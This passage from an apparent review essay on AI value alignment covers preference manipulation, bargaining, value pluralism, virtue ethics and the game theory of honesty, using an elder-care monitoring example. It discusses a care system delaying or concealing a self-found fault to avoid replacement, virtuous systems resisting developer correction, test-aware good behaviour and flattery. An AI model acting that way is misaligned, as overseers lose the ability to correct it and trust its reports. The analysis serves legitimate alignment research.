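A better formula might not help, because the mathematics leaves out how a preference changed and whether the new one is good to have. The same rewards and transitions that describe Bob's case could describe someone who dreads exercise until a coach gets them used to it, yet many people would approve of the coach and condemn the system that converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a bias towards inaction or make contestable judgements about which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

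### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that designers must make those judgements, and they propose conditions on how a system may change people. They start from the claims that preferences have several layers, change over time, and form partly through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The resident may want to avoid an argument today, aim to keep her flat, think of herself as someone who copes alone, and value independence in general. More sensors could serve the first two layers but undermine the others.

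Preferences thus become part of the state that a controller has to manage. The system evolves according to

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, f),

where x is the state of the world, θ the person's layered preferences, b her beliefs, a the system's action, and f the way the system presents information and choices. The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from the distribution on the right. Separating a from f matters because asking the resident "Shall we keep you safe?" may influence her more than the sensor it refers to. The system cannot observe θ or b directly and has to infer them from what she says and does.

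It then maximizes an estimate of her well-being over the whole period, subject to five conditions:

- Inner coherence: the total disagreement among her layers of preference, with later disagreement discounted, stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, stays below a limit.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy. One limit applies to the distance at each step and another to the sum of the distances.
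- Epistemic integrity: the expected factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences does not increase from one step to the next.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this condition.

Bounded influence is the condition that the drift violates. Suppose the baseline is having no system, in which case n would have stayed at 0.2. With a limit of 0.1 on the distance, the system breaks the condition at the fourth step, when n reaches 0.31. With a limit of 1 on the sum, it does so at the ninth step. Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but it works because their formula measures distance from the baseline. The resident's normal level never moves by more than 0.03 in a step, so a true speed limit of 0.05 would allow the entire drift.

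The formula misses some kinds of influence because it compares average preferences. A system that moved n to 0 or to 0.4 with equal probability would count as having no influence. The baseline is also hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, where changing what pupils want may be part of the purpose. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, because staying close to it would preserve the harm.

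Their paper is a sketch with no experiments, and it does not specify the distance measures, the limits or the baseline. It improves on ParetoUD because it can allow a moderate, beneficial change that some possible self would object to. But the designer then makes the moral judgement by setting the limits, and doubling them doubles the permitted influence.

### Who measures endorsement, and how?

As a safeguard against manipulation, reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective. The more completely the system has changed the resident, the more easily it gets her endorsement. After 56 steps, she regards 0.77 as normal and may see nothing wrong with how she got there.

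Kanwal and Tran do not specify who should measure the resident's endorsement, how to elicit or infer it, which past events count as revisable, or how to combine the layers if she endorses the outcome on one and regrets it on another. If the care system measures her endorsement, it can meet the condition by influencing her answers. Her daughter could measure it instead, but she is a party to the dispute. The resident is the obvious person to ask, but asking her can shape the preference being measured, and Teng and colleagues' participants showed little sign of knowing that someone had influenced them.

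The timing of the interview also matters. Rahman and colleagues found a shift right after the conversation and almost none one task later, so a resident interviewed through the care system could give a different answer than she would the next day. A reasonable procedure would have an independent interviewer record her views before installation, then ask her again after a period without sensors and show her the earlier record. The break should remove temporary effects, but not persistent ones like those Teng and colleagues still found after two weeks.

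The record might show that the resident now accepts something that would once have appalled her. She may have adapted sensibly to growing frailty, or the system may have worn her down. The interviewer can't tell which from the two preferences alone, and would have to look at the reasons she gives and at what the system did in the meantime.

### Selection among many systems

Suppose every developer sets a limit on influence. Competition could still push the systems people actually use away from it. Shi and colleagues' results suggest how, since a system that makes people want to return will gain users. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, a recent theoretical preprint, models this kind of pressure in a population of AI agents with different goals. Developers pull each agent's goal towards a target k*, while agents whose goals help them capture resources gain a larger share. Let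 k̄ be the average goal, weighted by resources. It changes at the rate

−γ·(k̄ − k*) + V·g.

Here γ is the control gain, the strength of the developers' pull. V is the variance of goals among the agents, and g is the selection pressure, which measures how much faster an agent grows if its goal departs from the target. The average stops moving when the two terms cancel, at a distance of V·g/γ from the target. If V is 0.2, g is 0.5 and γ is 1, the population settles

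0.2 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.1

away from its target, even though the developers never stop correcting it. Doubling γ halves the distance to 0.05, and so does halving g. Only removing the selection pressure or the variation brings it to zero.

If selection grows stronger as the population moves away from the target, stability also requires control to grow faster than selection does. For example, let x be the distance from the target, and suppose selection increases x at a rate of 0.1 + 1.2x while control reduces it at a rate of γx. With γ = 1, the distance changes at a rate of 0.1 + 0.2x and keeps growing. With γ = 2, it settles at 0.125.

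Qian infers that developers and regulators should change incentives before they spend more on oversight, because oversight opposes the drift without removing its cause. The formula supports this description of oversight, but it contains no costs, so it can't show that changing incentives should come first. Taxing a profitable kind of engagement, for example, may be harder than inspecting the systems that rely on it.

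Qian acknowledges that the mathematics is standard, and the attempt to confirm it on real agents failed. In 72 runs with populations based on Claude Opus 4.8, the agents' goals converged until too little variation remained to test the formula. Qian therefore limits the result to its "mathematical scope". In an exploratory observation from the same runs, every population near a tipping point returned to the target when the reward for departing from it was lowered, while stronger control had no effect. This fits the advice about incentives, but the change was abrupt, whereas the formula predicts a gradual response.

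## Value pluralism and what a bargain presupposes

Bargaining and feedback control both put numbers on what people care about, as utilities, floors or set points. Many philosophers doubt that values allow this. Their doubts come from three separate claims:

- People disagree about values, as the resident and her daughter do about independence and safety.
- There are several basic values, not reducible to one. This is value pluralism. On this view, the resident's independence and her friendships are separate goods, and not two sources of a single good such as pleasure.
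- Some values have no common scale. This is incommensurability. There would then be no exact amount of friendship that makes up for a given loss of independence.

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist, argued that values such as justice and mercy cannot all be fully realized together. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and held that no general rule ranks them.

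Someone can accept several basic values and still trade them at a fixed rate, so pluralism does not imply incommensurability. Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that incommensurability does not make comparison impossible either. The resident can be sure that her friendships matter more than a sea view without being able to say how many times more. Chang calls options "incomparable" only if they have no ranking of any kind. Bargaining theory can still work without an exchange rate if people can rank every option and every gamble. It is harder to apply if some rankings are missing too.

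### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some pairs of options have no ranking uses a small change to one option. Suppose the resident can stay in her flat, where she is independent, or move to a retirement village where her two oldest friends live. She has thought about both for months.

1. The flat is neither better nor worse for her than the village.
2. The flat with £10 a month off the rent is better than the flat at the current rent.
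3. The cheaper flat is not better than the village.
4. Therefore the flat and the village are not equally good either.

If the flat and the village were equally good, anything better than the flat would also be better than the village, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premises 1 and 3 rest on her considered judgement that neither place is better and that £10 does not decide between them. Joseph Raz made the argument in 1986 using a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences back to the 1950s.

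If the argument is sound, no utility function can represent the resident's preferences, because such a function ranks every pair of options. Critics have three main replies.

The simplest reply is that she does not know which place is better. She may have misjudged how lonely the flat will become, and with more information she would see that one option is better. An assistance game treats her as someone with a definite θ that the machine has yet to learn. This reply is plausible when the options are unfamiliar, but less so when someone has lived in both places and still cannot rank them.

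James Griffin and John Broome instead blamed vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs doesn't settle, and "better" may have them too. It would then be neither true nor false that the village is better than the flat. On this reading, premise 1 is not strictly true, so the argument fails. More information wouldn't settle the comparison, but every way of making "better" precise would yield a complete ranking.

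Ruth Chang accepts the argument but denies that the options are incomparable. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could run from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang holds that one such small step cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

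Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain would be a heap. The objection weakens Chang's case for parity but does not show that the flat and the village are equally good.

The replies lead to different designs. If the resident lacks information, the care system should help her find out more. If the two homes are on a par, further questions will not reveal a ranking, and the system should leave the choice to her.

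### What the formal methods need

Nash's rule handles disagreement well. Because it is scale-invariant, nobody has to compare the resident's gains with her daughter's or decide whose values are correct. The rule is also compatible with pluralism, provided each party can weigh her own values against one another. The resident's utility of 1 − m, for example, might combine privacy, dignity and habit.

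Incommensurability within one person is a more serious problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only if the person can rank any two options. If she cannot, she has no utility u₁ to enter into the product of gains. A designer could give each of her values its own delegate, as a moral parliament does for moral theories, but would then have to decide how to weight the delegates.

Feedback control requires less than bargaining does, because a floor for privacy and a floor for safety each need only a measure of one value, with no exchange rate between them. But if no monitoring level meets both floors, the multiplier method from the section on feedback settles on a compromise that depends on the scales used to measure privacy and safety. If many levels meet both floors, the system needs another criterion for choosing among them.

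### Repairs and what they leave undecided

One repair replaces a person's single utility function with a set of them. Suppose the resident also cares about her own safety, so that her utility is

w·(1 − m) + (1 − w)·√m,

where w is the weight she gives to privacy. She cannot give an exact weight, but she rejects anything below 0.6. If the care home scores 0.2 on privacy and 0.3 on safety, and her daughter's utilities stay the same, Nash's rule gives these results:

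| Weight on privacy, w | Monitoring level, m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 |

Under every weight in the set, the resident prefers monitoring at 0.39 to monitoring at 0.65. The weights still lead to different bargains because Nash's rule also uses the size of her losses. The set therefore narrows the answer to a range, and someone still has to choose within it. The range also depends on the set's limits, and would extend to 0.88 if she allowed weights down to 0.5.

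If each option has a range of values and one option counts as better only when its whole range is higher, a small improvement may not count as better. For example, if a flat is worth between 4 and 6 and the same flat at a lower rent is worth between 4.1 and 6.1, the ranges overlap, so the cheaper flat does not count as better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no representation by ranges can capture parity. A set of weights avoids the problem with the rent because, under each weight, both flats are on the same scale.

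Another repair is to accept incomplete preferences and let the system choose any option that is not worse than another. Each such choice seems reasonable on its own, and Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, defends the possibility of justified choice between incomparable options. But a series of these choices can still go wrong. Suppose the resident swaps the cheaper flat for the village, which is permissible because the village is not worse. She then swaps the village for the flat at full rent, which is permissible for the same reason. She ends up in the same flat, paying £10 more a month.

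Broome answers that choosing the village over the cheaper flat also commits her to choosing it over worse versions of the flat, unless she disowns her earlier choice. A system could similarly record the options it has given up and never accept anything worse than one of them. This rule prevents the loss, but it makes decisions depend on history, so two residents with the same values and options might get different results.

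Incomplete preferences also disrupt the efficiency axiom. Suppose the resident and a friend are negotiating about where each will live, and both regard the flat and the village as on a par, with or without a £10 discount on either. They have four possible agreements:

| Agreement | Resident | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat with discount | Village |
| 2 | Flat | Flat with discount |
| 3 | Village with discount | Flat |
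| 4 | Village | Village with discount |

Agreement 1 is better than 2 for the resident and not worse for her friend. Likewise, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. If an efficient agreement is one that nobody can improve on without making someone worse off, none of the four is efficient. The philosopher Brian Hedden traces such cycles to the words "not worse". If an improvement has to be better for one person and at least as good for everyone else, the cycle disappears, because a home on a par with another is not at least as good as it. But then none of the four agreements beats any other, so efficiency doesn't rule out any of them.

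Ordinal procedures use only rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. For example, each woman could first accept only her favourite monitoring level, then also her second choice, and so on until both accept the same level. With seven levels from 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, they agree on 0.4. If the installer adds 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 to the menu, they agree on 0.2, although neither woman's preferences have changed. The procedure needs no utilities, but whoever writes the menu influences the result. It also needs a complete ranking from each party, which the parties may not have if the small-improvement argument is right.

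### The Specification Trap

All these repairs narrow the choice and then leave a remainder. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the remainder is fatal to any fixed specification of values, whether it is a reward function, a list of principles or a set of learned preferences. The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. A click on one answer may express a moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and more clicks will not show which.
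- Values are plural and incommensurable, so no consistent utility function represents them completely.
- An AI system changes the world for which its values were specified. An assistant may have to obtain users' consent, for example, and then build such trust that they consent to things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" no longer protects what it was meant to protect.

Researchers have partial solutions to each problem, but Spizzirri argues that these solutions undermine one another. Collecting more data does not help if the data reflect conflicting values. Keeping several objectives separate requires someone to decide how important each one is, which cannot be determined from the data, and the meaning of the objectives may change once the system is in use. Finding a set of Pareto-efficient policies still leaves the system to pick one, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary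 choice, or a human decision every time.

Spizzirri blames closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the people and circumstances it governs. Frequent retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. The alternative is an "open specification", in which the system's goals and moral concepts keep developing through contact with people.

A feedback loop does not meet this standard, because it corrects the care system's actions while the floor and the definition of m stay fixed. If designers let the floor follow the resident's current preferences, they risk the drift described in the last section. Negotiation inside a system has a similar limit, because the simulated parties can raise only the concerns their designer gave them. Real people can raise others. The resident might complain that the sensors have made her daughter stop phoning, a loss that no utility function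 in the model includes. Regular renegotiation can bring in such concerns if people can add issues as well as update their numbers.

The argument from pluralism is weaker than Spizzirri suggests. Spizzirri infers from the lack of a common measure that no weighting is correct, and then treats the remaining choice as a failure of alignment. But as Chang notes, options can be ranked without a common unit. Where they can't be ranked, choosing either may be permissible, and people make such choices without abandoning their values. An open specification requires the same choices. Spizzirri accepts this and describes it as a way of living with pluralism, which is also the most that humans do.

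The problem of changing circumstances is harder to dismiss, but it applies more to autonomous systems that reshape their surroundings than to bounded tools under outside supervision. Spizzirri considers closed specifications often adequate for such tools, and a system that only adjusts sensors might be one. Another objection is that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution. Spizzirri concedes that this objection "has force" and leaves the constructive work to later papers.

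### Thicker models of value

Critics of utility functions object to a common practice. For the review introduced in the first section, Smart and colleagues ranked 576 papers by citations and kept 94 that treated values as a central topic. Two readers scored each paper on 13 questions, such as whether it treats values as measurable and whether it names the people whose values it concerns. Each question had two possible answers plus "not applicable".

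| Finding | Share of papers | How often pairs of readers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Does not specify whose values | 91% | 80% |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% |
| Describes values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% |

The first three figures are fairly reliable, but the last is not. Readers agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper assumes one basic value or several. Either the papers or the question may be unclear. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70.

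Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value". Their larger aim is to align AI systems and institutions together, so that a wish for friendship does not turn into "daily active users" for a platform and then into quarterly revenue for investors. They make three complaints about preferences:

- Preferences mix values with other influences. Someone who puts work before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure.
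- Preferences contain no reasons, as the example of the train traveller in the first section showed.
- Preferences turn shared practices into private benefits. People applaud to express appreciation, and a utility for clapping misses that.

Written principles contain reasons but can be interpreted in different ways. For example, an assistant told to be helpful could respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. A thick model would impose some structure on what counts as a value, much as grammar constrains how sentences are formed without determining what people say.

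Edelman and colleagues' main example is moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in making a good choice. Someone who first wanted to quote the Bible might end up describing chances for the girl to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method builds a graph from these judgements and uses it to pick the best-supported values.

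In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent considered the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people can accept the method, but it does not show that the winning values are wiser or that the interviewer had no influence on the answers.

Reasons are useful in negotiation because they can reveal new agreements, whereas Nash's rule takes the feasible set as given. If the resident explains that she objects to her daughter knowing who visits her, the installer can leave the front door unmonitored and put a fall detector in the bathroom. The installer would not have found this option from her preference for a lower m alone.

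Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI negotiators could commit to values instead of revealing their utility functions or source code. A utility function ranks outcomes, while a commitment to honesty indicates how an agent will behave in situations nobody listed in advance. Agents that know each other's values could then search for agreements that serve them both, and check whether they could justify a proposal to everyone it affects.

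This is still a proposal without a formal theory. Edelman and colleagues ask how to formalize such commitments so that they guarantee cooperation, how to stop agents from claiming principles they do not hold, and how to test an agent's integrity or judge whether an agreement is justifiable. Until researchers answer these questions, nobody can calculate when keeping a commitment is in an agent's interest, as they can for strategies in a game. Thick models do not remove incommensurability either. They may show that one value includes what matters in another, but the resident could explain perfectly her reasons for choosing the flat and her reasons for choosing the village and still have no ranking of the two.

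### Living with disagreement, and what should stay off the table

Political philosophers have defended agreement without shared values on other grounds. Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that a moral rule has authority over people only if each has sufficient reason to accept it, and that their reasons may differ. Everyone ranks the possible rules, and any rule that someone considers worse than having no rule is rejected. Usually several remain, and Gaus left the choice among them to the gradual process by which societies settle on conventions. In the care example, all levels between 0.09 and 0.8 would pass this test. The approach respects disagreement but gives a care system no immediate way to choose among these levels.

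Ryan Muldoon went further towards bargaining in *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016). He argued that people who see the world differently can gain from their differences, much as trading partners do, and that they should treat their agreements as provisional. Provisional agreements suit a system that renegotiates regularly. John Rawls worried that such an agreement, resting on a balance of interests and power, would last only as long as the balance did.

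Another objection is that some things should not be for sale. In Raz's example, someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz held that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes companionship possible. He thought that someone who took the money would be choosing a different kind of life rather than acting against reason, so he did not claim that companionship is worth more than any sum.

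Chang replies that these are cases of "emphatic comparability". If friendship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, yet people rank friendship higher, at least up to some threshold. People also trade such values against each other more than they admit. A doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day can work 16 and have a good dinner without misjudging the value of life.

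Both views are a problem for a system that learns values from choices. Suppose the daughter offers her mother £500 a month to accept a camera in the bedroom, and her mother refuses. A system following the standard recipe would infer that the mother values her privacy at more than £500 a month, and might suggest a higher offer. But she may have meant that her bedroom is not part of the negotiation. If no sum could compensate her for the camera, an ordinary utility function can still represent her preferences, as long as the utility of money has an upper limit. But if she would also refuse every payment for any risk of losing her privacy, however small, her preferences violate another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and no such function can represent them.

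Designers can respect such a refusal by removing the camera from the feasible set before bargaining starts and having a barrier filter enforce the ban. A ban also protects people with weak fallbacks, because the daughter cannot use the threat of the care home to get her mother to agree to a camera if her mother has no power to agree to one. But it also prevents residents who want the camera from agreeing to it. Bargaining cannot determine which rights to exclude from bargaining, since the parties would then be trading over the exclusions.

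## Virtue, practical wisdom and the limits of set points

Someone has to judge that a sensor in the hallway is open to negotiation and a camera in the bedroom is not. Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that centre on this kind of judgement. They ask what a person of good character would be like, whereas consequentialism judges actions by their results and deontology by rules or duties. A virtue is a stable disposition to perceive, feel and act well, such as honesty or courage. Some AI researchers want to build on this tradition, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes cultivating virtues and human flourishing as part of alignment.

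### Habit, the mean and practical wisdom

Aristotle argues in *The Nicomachean Ethics* (around 350 BC) that people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills. They become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. Practice can also do harm, since playing badly produces bad players.

A person can do a just act without being just, as she can write a correct sentence by luck or from dictation without knowing any grammar. To act justly in the full sense, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Her feelings matter too, because someone who gives up a pleasure and resents it is not yet temperate. By this standard, a care system is not honest if it tells the resident the truth only because a filter blocks every lie.

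Aristotle defines virtue of character as a mean between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness. But the mean is "relative to us". If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, which may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Some actions, such as theft and murder, have no mean because they are wrong in any amount.

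Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when several considerations apply. In the sixth book of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle describes it as deliberating well about the good life as a whole, and says general knowledge is not enough. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. People learn such particulars through experience, which is why he thinks the young can be good mathematicians but not practically wise.

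### Is the mean a set point?

A set point looks like a modern version of Aristotle's mean, because excess and deficiency both count as failures. Aristotle writes of a mark that a person looks to while increasing or relaxing his effort, which could also describe feedback control.

The difference is where the mark comes from. Suppose the resident's set point of seven carer visits is right for an ordinary week, but she needs more company after a friend dies and less when her daughter comes to stay. The table compares a controller that always delivers exactly seven visits with a human organizer who notices these changes but always misses the right number by one.

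| Week | Visits she needs | Squared error, controller at 7 | Squared error, organizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| After her friend's death | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Daughter staying | 2 | 25 | 1 |

The controller's total error is 41 and the organizer's is 3. But the controller measures an error of zero every week because it compares the number of visits with seven, so nothing in the loop would reveal the problem.

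An engineer could make the set point vary with the person and the occasion, and many real controllers do change their targets on a schedule. This would fix the example, but the rule for choosing the target would then have to contain everything Aristotle meant by practical wisdom, and the feedback loop would only carry out the result. Aristotle saw this difficulty himself, and writes that advising someone to aim at the mean is true but unhelpful, like telling a patient to take whatever medicine a competent doctor would prescribe. In his definition, the person of practical wisdom determines the mean, and virtue "both finds and chooses" it.

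The target is also not always an amount. Anger is appropriate when a person feels it at the right time, towards the right people, with the right motive and in the right way. Moderate anger is still wrong if it is directed at an innocent carer, and seven visits are still wrong if they happen at five in the morning.

A machine might still be able to find the mean. Aristotle compares grasping particulars to perceiving that a figure is a triangle, and neural networks are good at recognizing patterns that nobody can state as rules. Acts that have no mean are even easier to handle, since a barrier filter can block them. But the hard part is then learning what each situation calls for, and control theory offers little help with that.

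### Promoting honesty honestly

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human flourishing consists partly of rational activity, such as doing mathematics or being a friend.
2. In such activity, means and ends are hard to separate. A frank conversation deepens a friendship, and it is also part of what friendship is.
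3. These activities are practices. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources in which actions that meet the standards well tend to bring about more such actions. Grietzer cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to generate more good mathematics of many kinds.
4. Someone committed to a practice promotes it by acting well within it. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly". A scientist who cares about truth publishes good research and does not bribe reviewers.
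5. An agent that maximizes a separate goal cannot value a practice in this way. If it wanted as much excellent philosophy as possible, it would have to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, a question with only arbitrary answers.
6. Virtues such as honesty and kindness have the same structure as practices, but they apply in every area of life. An AI system should therefore promote honesty honestly and kindness kindly.

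Grietzer also sketches a decision rule. An action's score is the sum of two parts, one for how honest the action is and one for how much honesty it will lead to later. Both parts have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. With invented numbers, the score could be

10h + 4·(1 − e^(−N/100)),

where h is the honesty of the action, from 0 to 1, and N is the expected number of honest acts the system will perform later. Suppose the care system finds a fault in itself and expects a less honest product to replace it if it reports the fault.

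| Action | h | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fault at once | 1 | 50 | 11.6 |
| Report it a day late | 0.9 | 300 | 12.8 |
| Conceal it | 0 | 1,000,000 | 4.0 |

A system that simply maximized future honesty would conceal the fault. Under Grietzer's rule, future honesty can never add more than 4 points, so the system will not give up more than 0.4 of its present honesty to get it. But it still accepts the delay, and how much it accepts depends on limits the designers choose. Grietzer grants that such an agent can still be described as maximizing expected utility, though the function would look unnatural because it mixes actions with outcomes.

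### Why such agents might be stable, and where a practice ends

Grietzer's case for stability rests on learning and selection. When honest conduct succeeds, that success reinforces it. A system that pursues honesty by other means reinforces those means instead. Grietzer compares this to a government that sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and raises the force's budget whenever the police report finding an enemy. The force may grow until it distorts the government's efforts.

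This works only if acting honestly is an effective way to promote honesty, at least in ordinary circumstances, which Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. For training, the condition also requires that a system can become more capable without becoming less honest, much as an engineering manager can learn to be more effective while remaining nice. Whether AI systems meet it is an empirical question, and Grietzer reports no experiments.

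Some harmful ways of acting can also reinforce themselves, as Grietzer acknowledges. A chatbot that earns high ratings by flattering its users, for instance, will learn to flatter more, and so promotes flattery by flattering. The stability argument therefore explains how a virtue could last once a system has it, but training has to instil the right one first.

Grietzer's own doubts are about where the boundaries of a practice lie. A mathematician at work picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines, and it is unclear which of these count as doing mathematics. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers, or turn the Earth into computing hardware. Grietzer thinks a practice like mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude turning the Earth into hardware, but that the issue is not simple.

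Part of Grietzer's answer is a separate support practice that handles resources and maintenance, as a couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. But a therapist AI serving a couple on Mars might take over the Earth to serve them better. Grietzer therefore relies on the general virtues to govern how practices affect everything outside them. The boundary problem now applies to the virtues, because someone still has to determine what respect for outsiders requires.

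### Virtues in place of rules

*Aligning to Virtues* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, arrives at a similar proposal by comparing what developers could align AI to. A system with consequentialist values has a reason to seek power, which brings it into conflict with people who don't share those values. Fixed rules are safer but too rigid. An obedient system will help its user harm others.

On this view, virtues generalize rules. Someone who follows a rule against lying may still mislead people with true statements, while an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly. Virtue also involves attending to context, since an instruction that is harmless when one AI system follows it may be dangerous when a million do. Virtues also support cooperation, because honest agents can trust one another and they give one another reasons to stay honest. The approach is already influencing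 practice, as in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One is that virtues are vague, since people agree that kindness and duty are good but disagree about whom to be kind to and what they have a duty to. A clever agent can also redescribe a situation to suit itself, for instance by deciding that an opponent broke his word and that attacking him is therefore just. Grietzer's decision rule has the same problem, because somebody has to rate how honest or kind each action is. One could reasonably reply that rules need interpretation too, but a rule at least leaves less room for it.

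Verifying that alignment has worked is even harder because, as the post concedes, virtues leave AI systems more leeway. Developers often test systems by placing them in staged situations where they could misbehave, and a system that recognizes the test may behave well only during the test. The post also counts it as an advantage that a virtuous system might resist retraining by people who want to misuse it. But such a system may also resist correction by its developers, who may not know beforehand whether they have instilled the virtues they intended.

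A third objection is that a fair and honest AI system will lose to one that does whatever it takes to win. Game theory can make this objection more precise.

### Does honesty pay?

Suppose AI agents meet in pairs and agree to exchange favours. An agent that keeps the agreement loses 1 and gives its partner 3. If both keep it, each gains 2. If only one does, the cheat gains 3 and the honest agent loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. An agent therefore does better by cheating, whatever its partner does.

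If the same two agents may deal again, honesty can benefit even an agent that has no honest character. If a cheated partner never cooperates again, an agent gains more by keeping the agreement every time than by cheating once, provided the probability of another exchange is above a third. A purely selfish agent would behave honestly under these conditions, but it would cheat in the last exchange if it knew which one that was.

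An honest disposition matters most between strangers who meet only once, and there it pays only if others can recognize it. Let h be the share of honest agents, and suppose an honest agent spots a cheat with probability d and refuses to deal with it, so that both get 0. The average gains are

- honest agents: 2h − (1 − h)(1 − d)
- cheats: 3h(1 − d)

Honest agents do better when d, the share of cheats they spot, is greater than 1/(1 + 2h), where h is the share of agents who are honest. If 90 per cent of agents are honest, they need to spot 36 per cent of cheats. If half are honest, they need to spot half, and if only 10 per cent are, 83 per cent. The objection about unscrupulous competitors is therefore right only when cheats are hard to recognize or honest agents are rare. An honest system also gains little if nobody can tell it from a dishonest one. One reader of the post concluded that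 researchers need better ways to inspect a model's internal workings.

David Gauthier, whose bargaining theory also limited the use of threats, made a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement*. He held that it is rational to become the kind of person who keeps agreements with others of the same kind, as long as people can judge one another's dispositions well enough.

### Stenseke's virtuous agents

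In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) tested whether artificial agents can learn such dispositions. In a tragedy of the commons, each person gains by taking more from a shared resource, but all lose if everyone does. Stenseke simulated this problem in BridgeWorld, where agents have to balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper.

In Stenseke's system, artificial neural networks represent the agents' virtues and turn information about the situation into an action. After the agent acts, a learning system adjusts the networks according to whether the action raised or lowered the agent's *eudaimonia* (Greek for "flourishing"), a reward that the designer defines. The designer thus sets the values, and the agents learn from experience how to act on them. Stenseke reports that the agents learned to handle cooperation problems and showed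 core features of virtue ethics, including dispositions that develop through experience.

The experiment turns some of the theory into a working program, which earlier work had mostly only proposed. But what the agents learn depends on how the designer defines flourishing. They might learn very different habits if it meant only having plenty of resources than if it included the survival of others. What agents learn also depends on the designer's definitions in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi study learning agents with predefined moral rewards.

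A virtue ethicist may reject this reduction for two reasons. First, representing flourishing as a reward makes it a result that virtue helps to produce. For Aristotle, good action is itself an end, and virtue requires choosing it for its own sake, which a person who is honest for the sake of a reward does not do. Game theorists have a good reply to this complaint about motives, which is that they are explaining why honest dispositions survive, and an agent with such a disposition need not think about its payoff at all.

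The second reason is that dispositions that sustain cooperation need not be virtues. The members of a price-fixing cartel may be loyal to one another and quick to punish cheats, yet their cooperation harms everybody else. The payoffs in a game show which dispositions last among its players, but not whether the players are cooperating on something good or have left someone out.

### A roadmap for training character

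Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, accept the reward framework but want to train and test for lasting dispositions within it. They argue that rules break down in ambiguous or changing conditions, and that a single reward hides trade-offs and invites systems to game it. Their roadmap has four parts:

- Social learning: agents pick up good habits by watching others, even if those others are imperfect.
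- Several objectives: each virtue has its own component of the reward, with minimum levels where necessary.
- A virtue prior: training penalizes the agent for departing from a template of good behaviour.
- More traditions: designers also draw on Confucian, Daoist and Persian ethics, and state which values their tests assume.

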